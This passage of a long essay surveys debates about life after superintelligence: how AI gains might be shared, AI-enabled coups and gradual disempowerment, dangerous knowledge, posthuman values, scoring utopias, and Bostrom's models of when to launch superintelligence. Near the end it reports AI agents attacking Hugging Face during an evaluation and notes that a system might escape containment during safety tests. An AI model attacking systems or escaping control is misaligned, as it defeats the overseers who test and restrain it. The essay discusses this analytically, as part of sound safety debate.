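The simplest proposal is a public dividend, in which the government taxes capital and pays everyone an equal amount. In the hundredfold example, a 10% tax on capital income would raise 990, more than 16 times what all workers earned before. The government could easily afford the dividend, but people who relied on it would depend on the government's continued willingness to pay. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. A national dividend also would not go to foreigners. If the leading AI companies were all American, a farmer in Malawi would get a share only if Americans chose to give her one.

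AI companies and their shareholders could instead pledge in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, the blogger nescio13 (2026) quotes MacAskill as expecting "a huge unlock of charitable money" from Anthropic's stock market flotation, and adds that this depends on people keeping their word. The donors would also choose the causes, and the rest of the world would have no right to the money.

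Companies can change their terms, too. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said any excess would go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares.

A third option is to spread ownership of the companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and that people worldwide should be able to buy their shares. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign states could invest, perhaps up to 20% each, and charities and state investment funds could hold shares for people too poor to buy any.

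Bostrom prefers this to a new international body because property law already exists and works fairly well. Powerful shareholders in many countries would have a reason to defend it, and a rival state that owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race against it. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", and says he isn't highly convinced of it.

The obvious objection is that rich people own most shares. Bostrom replies by comparing his plan with a project owned by the American government, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If all Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any, the figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Taxes on the companies' profits would make his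 plan look better still.

This is a good argument against nationalization, assuming the American government would share nothing abroad. It is less comforting to someone outside the United States who owns no shares, because they would get no profits under either plan. Buying shares late may not help much, because once investors expect superintelligence, the price will already include much of the expected gain.

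Sharing profits also doesn't mean sharing control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. He says both profits and votes would ideally be widely spread, but existing owners have little reason to give up their votes.

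In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that powerful people might agree to share because, when the gains are enormous, a guaranteed 80% of them is much better than an 80% chance of all of them. Suppose that the gains total 1,000 times a leader's present wealth, that losing would leave her where she is now, and that each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to her. An 80% chance of three tenfold increases is worth 2.4 of them, or a guaranteed increase of about 250-fold, so she should accept any guaranteed share above about a quarter of the total.

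This works for people who want wealth for what it buys, since the first million improves a life more than the thousandth. A leader who wants to dominate her rivals won't be satisfied with 250 times as much if they have 750 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that such a deal would be very hard to make binding. America and China might agree to share while neither knew who would win, but the winner would then have nothing to gain by keeping the agreement. AI might eventually be able to enforce treaties, but the parties would have to make this one before they had such an AI.

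### What if the machines obey?

The proposals for sharing the gains all assume that courts, voters or treaties can still restrain the people who control AI. That may be harder if the AI does exactly what its owners want.

Even dictators depend on soldiers to put down protests and on officials to collect taxes, and either group can refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an army of obedient robots and a bureaucracy run by software would remove this check. A president could use such an army against his own country's constitution. Someone at the company that built the robots could add secret instructions, or a company with fast-growing robot factories could build its own army.

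They think this danger could come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because helping people who are already powerful is easier. If so, the rest of us couldn't ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, since the people who had taken over would control it.

The same could happen between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. On this view, the leader's AI would improve itself faster than any rival's, then design weapons and defences that made even nuclear deterrence useless. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own AI.

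In the growth equation, whether a small lead would become a large one depends on k. Suppose a is 1 per year, the leader starts at an intelligence of 1 and a rival starts at 0.9. If k = 1, the rival always has 90% of the leader's intelligence. If k = 2, then after 0.9 of a year the leader has reached 10 and the rival has reached only 4.7, or 47% of the leader's intelligence.

Delays would weaken this effect, as they weaken the intelligence explosion. A rival could also steal the leader's software or copy its methods. Turning intelligence into military dominance would require factories and tests, and the leader would have to be confident of finding every enemy submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The dominance doctrine therefore depends on several uncertain conditions, while a coup inside one country depends on fewer because the plotters may already control the army.

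MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and chip production among democratic countries, and to train AI to refuse to help with a power grab, even a legal one. Such training would have to cover hard cases, such as a president's order that might conflict with the constitution, and withstand the owners' attempts to remove it. If engineers can make an AI follow any instructions they like, the safeguard will work only while somebody else can inspect what they have done.

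### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without a coup or a hostile machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit this argument, known as gradual disempowerment, to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Governments, companies and cultures now have to take some account of ordinary people because they depend on them for work, decisions and ideas. If AI does all these things better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears.

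A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. In one scenario, five AI companies come to pay nearly all the taxes instead. Ministers start to worry more about losing a company than about losing voters' goodwill, and they let AI draft the laws because it drafts them well. Voters get their news and advice from AI too, some of it from those five companies. Each change may be sensible, and a country that refused to make them might fall behind its neighbours. After thirty years people can still vote, but their votes may have very little effect on what the government does.

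One reply is that ordinary people never had such control. A single vote almost never decides an election, and for most of history nearly everyone lived under rulers they hadn't chosen. Many of their descendants still became much richer and freer. Someone who has never influenced economic policy may not feel they have lost anything if an AI starts to run it well.

People don't steer civilization together now, but even medieval peasants had some power over their lords, who needed them to bring in the harvest. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's workforce, survivors in many places could demand higher pay. Gradual disempowerment would take away this older kind of power too.

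A better reply is that people can keep influence without being useful workers. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Citizens with honest AI advisers might also understand policy better than they do now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most customers to prefer honest AI. They also note that societies have tended to become more democratic as they grow richer. But most of those societies got rich through their citizens' work, and a government with another source of income can be rich without being democratic, as some oil states are. Pensioners are also safer when the government relies on soldiers and tax officials drawn from the public. There is therefore good reason to think that people would lose an important protection if their work were no longer needed, but it is unclear whether voting and property rights could work without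 that protection.

### Would safe machines be enough?

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that we could be in great danger even if every AI is safe and power stays widely spread, because the knowledge that AI produces may be dangerous whoever has it.

Nielsen gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Nature may contain much worse surprises, and a superintelligence might find them ten or a hundred times faster than we would. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity.

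He thinks restricting what an AI will do doesn't remove the problem, because a deep understanding of nature can nearly always be used for both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. They acknowledged that further training might get around this precaution, and researchers who use viruses to deliver gene therapy have a legitimate reason to want a model trained on them.

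Nielsen compares making AI safe with trying to make safe matches. Societies control fire mostly through measures outside the match, such as fire-resistant materials, alarms, building rules and fire brigades. In the United States, these cost over $300 billion a year as of 2014. He calls such work external alignment, and thinks societies will need an equivalent for every serious danger AI uncovers.

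Companies won't pay for most of this by themselves. They make products safer when accidents quickly hurt their customers, which helps explain why airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. They do much worse when the harm appears slowly or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos and air pollution. An AI company can take credit for a new drug but is unlikely to accept blame if somebody else uses the same science to make a weapon.

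Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people wrongly dismiss all existential risk from artificial superintelligence because they find rogue machines implausible. He also doubts that merging with machines would clearly help, since people with enhanced minds could discover weapons faster too.

The blogger nescio13 quotes a later note in which Nielsen asks us to imagine that all the technological problems of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to the ozone hole, had arrived in 1901, followed by equally hard sets in 1902 and 1903. Nielsen thinks this would have made the world extremely unstable and, in time, at risk of collapse. The blogger is sympathetic but less gloomy, because governments did manage several of these problems at once, even during the Cold War. It helped that a few superpowers could tell everyone else what to do. The blogger also thinks Nielsen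 gives markets too much credit for safe aircraft, since governments had to create the rules for certifying planes and investigating crashes.

The match comparison is also weak because a friendly superintelligence, unlike a match, could look for vaccines and defences as well as dangers. If it were far enough ahead of everyone else's AI, it might find the defence before anyone else found the weapon. But people would still have to build and install the defence, and the necessary lead would give enormous power to whoever controlled the AI.

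Spreading power to prevent tyranny can therefore make a recipe for ruin more dangerous. If 1,000 independent groups could each destroy civilization, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it is 63%. With ten such groups, it is 1%. We might reduce the danger by letting fewer groups have the technology or by watching all of them closely, but either would give somebody power over the rest.

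Nielsen accepts that safety will require surveillance, as it does with fire and nuclear material, and that surveillance gives the watchers power over everyone else. He wants systems whose design limits what the watchers can learn. Encryption might, for example, let a company that makes DNA to order check for dangerous sequences without seeing the rest of a customer's request. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to do this for every technology that would need it.

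## Would life after the singularity be worth living?

If the machines were friendly, the new medicines worked and everyone had a share of the wealth, people would have centuries of healthy life and no jobs to fill them. Optimists hope that greater minds would find far more to enjoy than we can. They also have to explain what people would do all day once machines could do everything better.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

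Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, counts someone as posthuman if at least one of three capacities greatly exceeds what any person can now reach without new technology. The capacities are healthspan, which is how long a person can stay fully healthy and active; cognition, which includes reasoning and the appreciation of music and humor; and emotion, which is the ability to enjoy life and respond fittingly to people and events. A woman who was as vigorous at 300 as at 30 would qualify even if she was otherwise like us.

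He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people alive to become posthuman. The second claim needs its own argument. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, but if doctors turned Bloggs into Haydn and nothing of Bloggs was left, it's hard to see what Bloggs would have gained.

Bostrom thinks most people already want longer healthy lives, even if they tell pollsters otherwise. In one survey, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% later said reaching 100 would be worth it if they had to exercise, watch their diet, and avoid alcohol and stress. The second question may have drawn more support because the restrictions made a long life sound like a real choice. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health,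 and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve.

These patients are better judges of life at 90 than a healthy 30-year-old is, and most of them wanted more of it. But their answers only support living somewhat longer than people do now, because nobody has yet lived for centuries in good health.

On cognition, Bostrom points out that gifted people seem at least as keen to improve as everyone else. A talented musician usually practises more than someone with no ear for music. If extra ability, like extra money, mattered less the more you had, we would expect the talented musician to practise less. It would also be an odd coincidence if extra ability stopped being rewarding at exactly the level of the best humans. Bostrom admits that he is relying on anecdotes, and that some people may be good at music because they were unusually keen to begin with.

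Bostrom makes a broader argument from our ignorance. A posthuman could have thoughts and feelings that our brains can't produce, so the range of possible posthuman lives is vastly larger than the range of human ones. He compares us to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley and has no reason to suppose that everything valuable lies inside it. The same argument suggests that some posthuman lives would be terrible. Bostrom accepts this, since he claims only that some would be good. But people would need a way to tell which ones before trying to become posthuman.

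### Happiness without pain

Pearce has a more specific goal. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he published online in 1995, he proposed using biotechnology to replace suffering with what he calls gradients of well-being. People would still feel better at some times than others, but their worst moments would be better than our best.

Pearce argues that differences in mood can guide behavior, so a mind doesn't need negative moods. Suppose moods now range from −10 to +10, and Pearce's technology moves the range to between +70 and +90. A woman who touched a hot stove would drop from 85 to 70. She would pull her hand away because 70 is worse than 85, much as we do because −8 is worse than +3. A mind stuck at +90 would have no such differences to guide it, and Pearce doesn't recommend that.

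Pearce often cites Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety because of rare mutations. She worked as a teacher, raised children and is by all accounts kind and cheerful, which suggests that a high mood doesn't have to make people useless or cold. But she has also burned herself and noticed only when she smelled it, so in her case, at least, a weaker signal doesn't warn of injury as well as ordinary pain does.

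Grief is a harder case than burns. If the woman's daughter died and her mood fell from 85 to 70, she would still feel better than anyone alive today feels at a wedding. Many people would think she hadn't understood what had happened. Pearce could reply that 70 would be the worst she had ever felt, and that she would mourn as sincerely as we do. But if 70 felt as bad to her as grief feels to us, her suffering would remain, with a higher number assigned to it.

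He can avoid this by separating how bad a feeling is from how much it matters to the person. Someone with untreatable pain doesn't suffer merely because she has known better days, so removing the pain would benefit her. It's less clear that people would want to remove all sorrow, or that they would be wrong to keep some.

### What else does a good future need?

Yudkowsky wrote the online essay series Fun Theory, mostly in late 2008 and early 2009, to try to say what a good future needs besides pleasure. He was responding to an old complaint, which George Orwell had made about socialist utopias, that nobody seems able to describe a perfect society a reader would want to live in.

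One of Yudkowsky's answers is challenge. A computer game with a button that wins it immediately would not be worth playing, so he would rather make work more absorbing than eliminate effort. Another is novelty. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man living as software rewires his mind to be enthralled by carving table legs, and carves enormous numbers of them. The man is never bored, but Yudkowsky finds the prospect dismal. He thinks real novelty has to teach you something, and the man would eventually have nothing left to learn from table legs. Like Vinge, Yudkowsky thinks a very long life would require a mind that keeps growing.

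Yudkowsky also wants people's choices to matter. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, humans live in comfort while far more intelligent machines called Minds make nearly all the important decisions. He objects that the humans have become minor characters in their own civilization. He would prefer a friendly AI that improved the background rules, for instance by removing death and disease, and then left people to shape their lives by their own efforts.

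People also enjoy expecting that things will get better, but that is hard to sustain over a long life. A life that improved by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times as good after a thousand years as it was at the start. At 0.1% a year it would be only 2.7 times as good, but hardly anyone would notice the improvement from one year to the next.

Fun Theory describes the tastes of an ambitious person who likes puzzles. A contemplative nun might want no more novelty than she already has, and a good future should have room for her. Yudkowsky's list is more useful for showing how much a machine that maximized only pleasure would leave out. But if machines can cure every disease and prove every theorem, it is hard to see where people would find challenges.

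### When effort has no practical point

Bostrom made this problem the subject of *Deep Utopia* (2024). He told The Independent that he hoped people would become "more broad-minded" about what we might want in the deep future. The book assumes that we avoid disaster, share the benefits fairly and reach the limits of technology. It describes several kinds of utopia, each of which solves more problems than the last:

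1. **Governance and culture.** Society has excellent laws and customs, but people still have to work.
2. **Post-scarcity.** Everyone has plenty of food, housing and other goods.
3. **Post-work.** Machines do all the jobs, so nobody needs human labour.
4. **Post-instrumental.** People have no practical need to make an effort in their free time either.
5. **Plastic.** People can change their own bodies, abilities and feelings however they like.

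Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. The main problem it creates is lost income, since people with money and free time can still learn languages, bring up children and get fit. *Positive visions for AI* describes the early stages, in which an AI assistant would handle everyone's paperwork and robots would wash the dishes and clean the toilet, all tasks that few people would miss.

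Deep redundancy goes further, because you would no longer need to do many things outside work either. A drug could keep you as healthy as running every morning would, and a machine could add to your brain overnight the Italian you would otherwise spend three years studying. The machine could choose your clothes better than you can because it would predict what you'd like, and it might be better than you at settling your baby. You could still do these things for pleasure, but in a plastic world you could have the same pleasure without doing them.

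Bostrom thinks several kinds of value would survive. The first three below don't require effort to have any practical use, while the last two give people new reasons to make an effort:

| What remains | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling delighted for most of the day |
| Richness of experience | Understanding a beautiful proof or hearing more in a piece of music |
| Activity for its own sake | Swimming because you want to be swimming |
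| Artificial purpose | Trying to win a game whose rules forbid outside help |
| Ties to other people and traditions | Playing at a friend's wedding because she asked you to |

Games can give people artificial purposes that machines can't fulfil for them. A robot can put a golf ball into a hole for you, but it can't win a round of golf for you, because the rules require you to hit the ball yourself. Chess suggests that such purposes are enough for many people. Computers have been much better than the world champion for about twenty years, but people still study openings, travel to tournaments and care who wins.

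Social ties may be even harder to replace. If you promised your grandmother that you would look after her garden, a robot couldn't keep that promise for you, even if it grew better roses. Such purposes last only as long as people want things from one another. Someone with an AI companion that is always patient and amusing might stop asking much of her friends.

Games and promises still seem small beside finding a cure for malaria. Anyone who lives for work like that would lose something, and these substitutes might not make up for it. But it would be perverse to keep malaria going so that doctors had a purpose. People who do such work usually care more about ending the disease than about being the ones who end it.

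*All Watched Over* (2026) raises a different worry, about dependence. Amodei took the title of his essay from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about humans living under the care of machines. He suggests, with many reservations, that AI systems in some future economy might hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. *All Watched Over* points out that this would make the AIs into parents who feed their human children and decide when to reward or punish them.

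Real parents expect to stop raising their children one day. If the machines keep improving, the people in their care would never grow up, however kindly the machines treated them. People would be much freer with an income they received by right, without having to please anyone. Yudkowsky's approach of changing the background rules would also make them much freer, though somebody would still have to decide the rules.

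### Would we get bored?

The best-known argument against living forever comes from *The Makropulos Case*, a 1973 essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams took his example from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, who drank an elixir of life and has been 42 for about 300 years. Everything now bores her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought her boredom was no accident. He argued that we have a reason to stay alive because of what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see your children grow up. A desire for a comfortable bed, by contrast, only concerns how you want to live if you are alive anyway. Elina therefore has to choose between repeating herself and outgrowing herself, the same choice that troubled Vinge. If her character stays the same, her categorical desires will run out. If it keeps changing, she has little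 reason at 300 to care whether the very different person she becomes by 3,000 is enjoying life.

Čapek's example makes endless life look worse than it has to be. Elina is alone, has to keep changing her identity and outlives everyone she loves, which could make a person miserable well before she ran out of interests. She would at least have company in a society where everybody lived for centuries.

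The philosopher John Martin Fischer, who debated immortality with Stephen Cave in a 2023 book, has pointed out that many pleasures don't wear out. You may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but good meals, sex, music and prayer can stay worthwhile if you space them out. This helps with boredom, but it does less to supply the kind of reason for living that Williams had in mind, since few people would say that good meals are what they live for.

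The more ambitious reply is that people could keep growing. In an essay on transhumanist values, Bostrom asks what would have become of Beethoven or Goethe if they had stayed healthy until now. He allows that they might have become rigid old men who talked only about their youth, but they might also have reached a maturity that no human has yet had time to reach. Williams would say that a Beethoven who had changed so much was no longer pursuing Beethoven's aims. Yet most 60-year-olds have aims they would not have understood at 15, and few teenagers think this gives them no reason to look after their health.

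Williams's argument also concerns endless life, which nobody has to commit to all at once. A thousand years is only about a dozen present lifetimes, and people who can stay healthy for as long as they like can also choose to stop extending their lives. He gives a good reason to keep that choice available, but much less reason to refuse the first few extra centuries.

### Would we lose what we care about?

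Agar, who thinks uploading is a bad gamble, does not object to making people somewhat healthier or cleverer, but in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he opposes raising abilities far beyond the human range. He argues that much of what we value in an activity depends on our being able to imagine ourselves doing it. A spectator can share some of what a marathon runner goes through in the last few miles, but could not relate in this way to a being that covered the distance in five minutes without getting tired, even though that being would be more useful for carrying messages. On this view, as an ability grows, the value of the enhancement to us rises at first and then falls.

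Bostrom replies that a posthuman could keep her old pleasures alongside the new ones, just as someone who learns to love Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. If old challenges became too easy, she could take on harder ones that we would not recognize. He also compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has lost interest in most of what delighted her at four, and we don't think it would have been kinder to keep her at that age. Perhaps we are like children who can't see why adults find romantic love so interesting.

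The comparison with childhood relies on adults' opinion of adulthood. Agar answers this kind of argument with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which alien copies replace the people of a small town. The copies are satisfied and recommend the change to everyone else, but their approval gives a resident no reason to let herself be replaced. Similarly, the fact that posthumans would be glad they had changed doesn't show that we should want to change.

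Bostrom gives a partial answer by listing the conditions under which a person would be most likely to survive enhancement. The changes would add abilities without taking any away. They would come slowly, and the person would freely choose each one. She would keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her friends, and the result would fit the story of her life. Growing up meets most of these conditions, unlike body snatching, which meets almost none.

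These conditions reduce the danger without removing it. Each step could look like an improvement to the person taking it, yet the last could produce someone the original person would have found repellent. Other people's choices would also put pressure on each person. Bostrom admits that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment was to a wife who didn't want him to change. He regards this as a special case, but most people have somebody they would not want to leave behind. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as wanting people to have broad discretion over which enhancements to use. That freedom is worth less to someone whose family and friends all now use a language she can't learn.

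### Rich, safe and disappointing

In her 2026 essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper imagines that AI goes well and makes the economy a hundred or even a thousand times larger, yet leaves most people with little to look forward to. She thinks such a powerful technology should let us build a world we are eager to live in, but that futurists are describing one we would merely resign ourselves to.

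The blogger Richard Hanania likes Piper's work but says this essay annoyed him. His irritation is understandable. Millions of children die every year of preventable diseases, and a parent who has lost a child might struggle to see a safe and rich world as a letdown. For anyone who is hungry, ill or stuck in a miserable job, abundance alone would be something to look forward to.

Piper can accept all this because she compares the future with what it could be as well as with the present. A world may be much better than ours and still waste most of its opportunities. The people most likely to feel let down are those who already have enough to eat and whose work gives them status and company, because they would lose the most from losing their jobs and gain the least from more possessions. Bostrom's list of remaining purposes suggests what they could do instead, but it doesn't cover who would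 set up the orchestras, leagues and festivals, or whether people would leave their AI companions to join them.

### Could a pleasant future still be a failure?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) takes the same thought much further. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live as they please and are all wonderfully happy. War has ended, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this future might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

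They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best future we could realistically hope for at 1. A future is "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5. A common-sense utopia could score far less for reasons that its happy inhabitants never noticed:

- They might create too few people, or too many, depending on which theory of population is right.
- They might own digital minds as we own software, when these minds deserved rights. Or they might give them votes and soon lose control of everything to a much larger digital population.
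- They might fill the world with blissful minds that had no friendships or knowledge, when those were what mattered. Or they might insist on friendship and knowledge when only bliss mattered.
- They might let whoever arrived first claim the other star systems.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors multiply. If there are five, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the last has an average score of 0.74, but its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07. If all five scores are random, the average future is worth only about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that.

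The result depends heavily on multiplying the scores. If we average the same five random scores instead, the best future in a thousand is worth about 0.87, and nearly 70% of futures are at least half as good as that. Multiplying makes sense for some pairs of goods, since a vast population is no use if everyone in it is miserable. It makes less sense for others, since a happy and free society would remain so even if it had the wrong policy on distant galaxies.

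Their other main reason for pessimism is scale. On theories such as total utilitarianism, which add up everyone's well-being, twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect at most 20 billion galaxies, so on these theories an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible well-being.

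A person who finds this absurd may prefer to put a ceiling on how good the future can be, so that a flourishing solar system could come close to it. One reply is that most theories with a ceiling are just as hard to satisfy. Suppose that one solar system of happy people takes us halfway to a ceiling of 1, that one of misery takes us equally far in the other direction, and that we count the two separately. A civilization with countless happy star systems and a single miserable one would then score no more than 0.5. A good score would be much easier to reach if we subtracted the misery from the happiness before applying the ceiling. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would be worth nothing, and adding one more happy solar system would bring the total halfway to the ceiling.

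These are problems for anyone who wants a complete theory of value, but the conclusion is hard to accept too. If a common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, we ought to prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Many people will be more certain that they should turn down the coin toss than of any theory that implies they should take it.

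The scores are also a poor guide to what life in those futures would be like. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren but could be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. That can satisfy someone who wants to know whether she would enjoy life after the singularity. The low score matters mainly to people who feel responsible for everyone who might ever live.

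We could reach utopia even if it is a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet many aeroplanes exist because engineers were trying to build them. Utopia is harder to aim for because people haven't agreed on its design. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

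He therefore argues against choosing a blueprint now. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which people would be well placed to reach an excellent future. One version is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, takes its time debating what a good life is. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to keep options open, such as preventing dictatorship, putting off decisions about who owns space and giving new global institutions an expiry date.

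This is a sensible response to not knowing what we want, and it suits a world where the nun, the chess player and the posthuman composer have to live together. But it can't postpone every decision. As soon as companies build digital workers that might be conscious, the law will treat them either as property or as something more, and the workers will live under that decision while the debate continues.

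## How much risk is the good future worth, and which route should come first?

Only people who live long enough can take part in a long debate about the ideal society. About 170,000 people die every day. A friendly superintelligence might be able to save most of them, but an unfriendly one might kill everybody. Optimists therefore have to decide how much risk to accept and how long to wait for the risk to fall. Some people who used to want superintelligence quickly now think we should make ourselves more intelligent first.

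### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and won't live long. Surgery could kill him, but if it works he gets many more years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that critics of AI sometimes make, because we are all going to die even if we don't build superintelligence.

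Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, on which only benefits and harms to particular people count. His calculations cover only people now alive, and he leaves the interests of future generations for other work.

His simplest model has two options, which are to launch superintelligence today or never to build it. The average person now has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that new medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. When x is the chance of failure, launching gives people more expected years if:

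(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as x is below about 97%. Even at a 90% risk, the average person could expect 140 years instead of 40. But that average combines a 10% chance of a very long life with a 90% chance that everyone dies today.

The limit is so high because the expected gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The limit also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as this one. If each year counts for about 3% less than the one before, the 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 of today's years and the 40 are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%.

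Most people also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He accounts for this by valuing longer lives on a curve based on health economics studies, where a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Without discounting, this lowers the limit on acceptable risk only to about 93%.

### How long should we wait?

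In practice people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom gives a formula for the delay that maximizes the expected years of people now alive:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 with it. If the fraction in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

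Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year in relative terms, which makes r about 0.051. The best wait is then 8.8 years, by which time the risk is 32%. Waiting the first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 52.5%, a relative gain of 5%, while about 2.5% of people die. By the ninth year, waiting another year would bring a relative gain of only about 2.3%, while about 2.5% of people would still die.

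The best wait is short when the risk falls either very slowly or very quickly. If the 50% risk fell by only 1% a year in relative terms, people would do best to launch immediately. If it halved every year, waiting 3.9 years would be enough to reduce it to about 3%.

Discounting lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the centuries people hope to gain more than the decades they might lose. A better life after the launch shortens it again:

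| Assumptions, starting from a 50% risk that falls 5% a year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |

With the 3% discount, even an infinitely good life afterwards wouldn't justify launching at once if the risk were above 52%. People would have so much to gain that they should first improve their chance of reaching that life.

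These waits are probably too short, because the model applies the same 2.5% annual chance of death to everyone. With more than 8 billion people, that would mean over 200 million deaths a year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the wait in the first row from 8.8 years to more than 28. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between the two.

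People's interests also conflict, which the average doesn't show. At the same 50% risk, an 80-year-old with eight years left should want to launch now, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would mean moving faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often can't wait. But an 80-year-old with grandchildren may care more about their remaining years than her own, and so prefer to wait.

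### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom expects most of the progress in safety to come in a burst once engineers have a system capable of superintelligence. Safety researchers, who until then can only study weaker systems, will be able to test that system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years as the easy problems run out.

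Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and six months of work halves it. By Bostrom's figures, just over 1% of people die during those six months, which is much less than the ten-percentage-point cut in risk, so the delay is worthwhile. If a further year would only reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, the 2.5% or so of people who would die in that year would outweigh the one-point cut, so the pause should end.

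He advises developers to reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is even better to speed up the first stage, so that the burst of safety work starts sooner.

He would also let test results determine the length of the pause. In one model, a system with a 95% risk of catastrophe passes a safety test only 5% of the time, while a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Such tests can catch an extremely dangerous system but are much worse at telling a fairly safe one from a rather dangerous one.

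This plan depends on developers being able to contain the system while they test it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before anyone had released them to the public. A much more capable system might escape during the tests that are the reason for the pause. Developers would also have to race until they are close to an enormous prize, then stop while their rivals catch up.

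Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to pause and work on safety, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most. Government bans could last longer, but he lists many ways they might backfire. Work could move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the ban ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, as each generation of leaders finds its own reasons to delay the launch. He concludes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

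### Would you take the deal?

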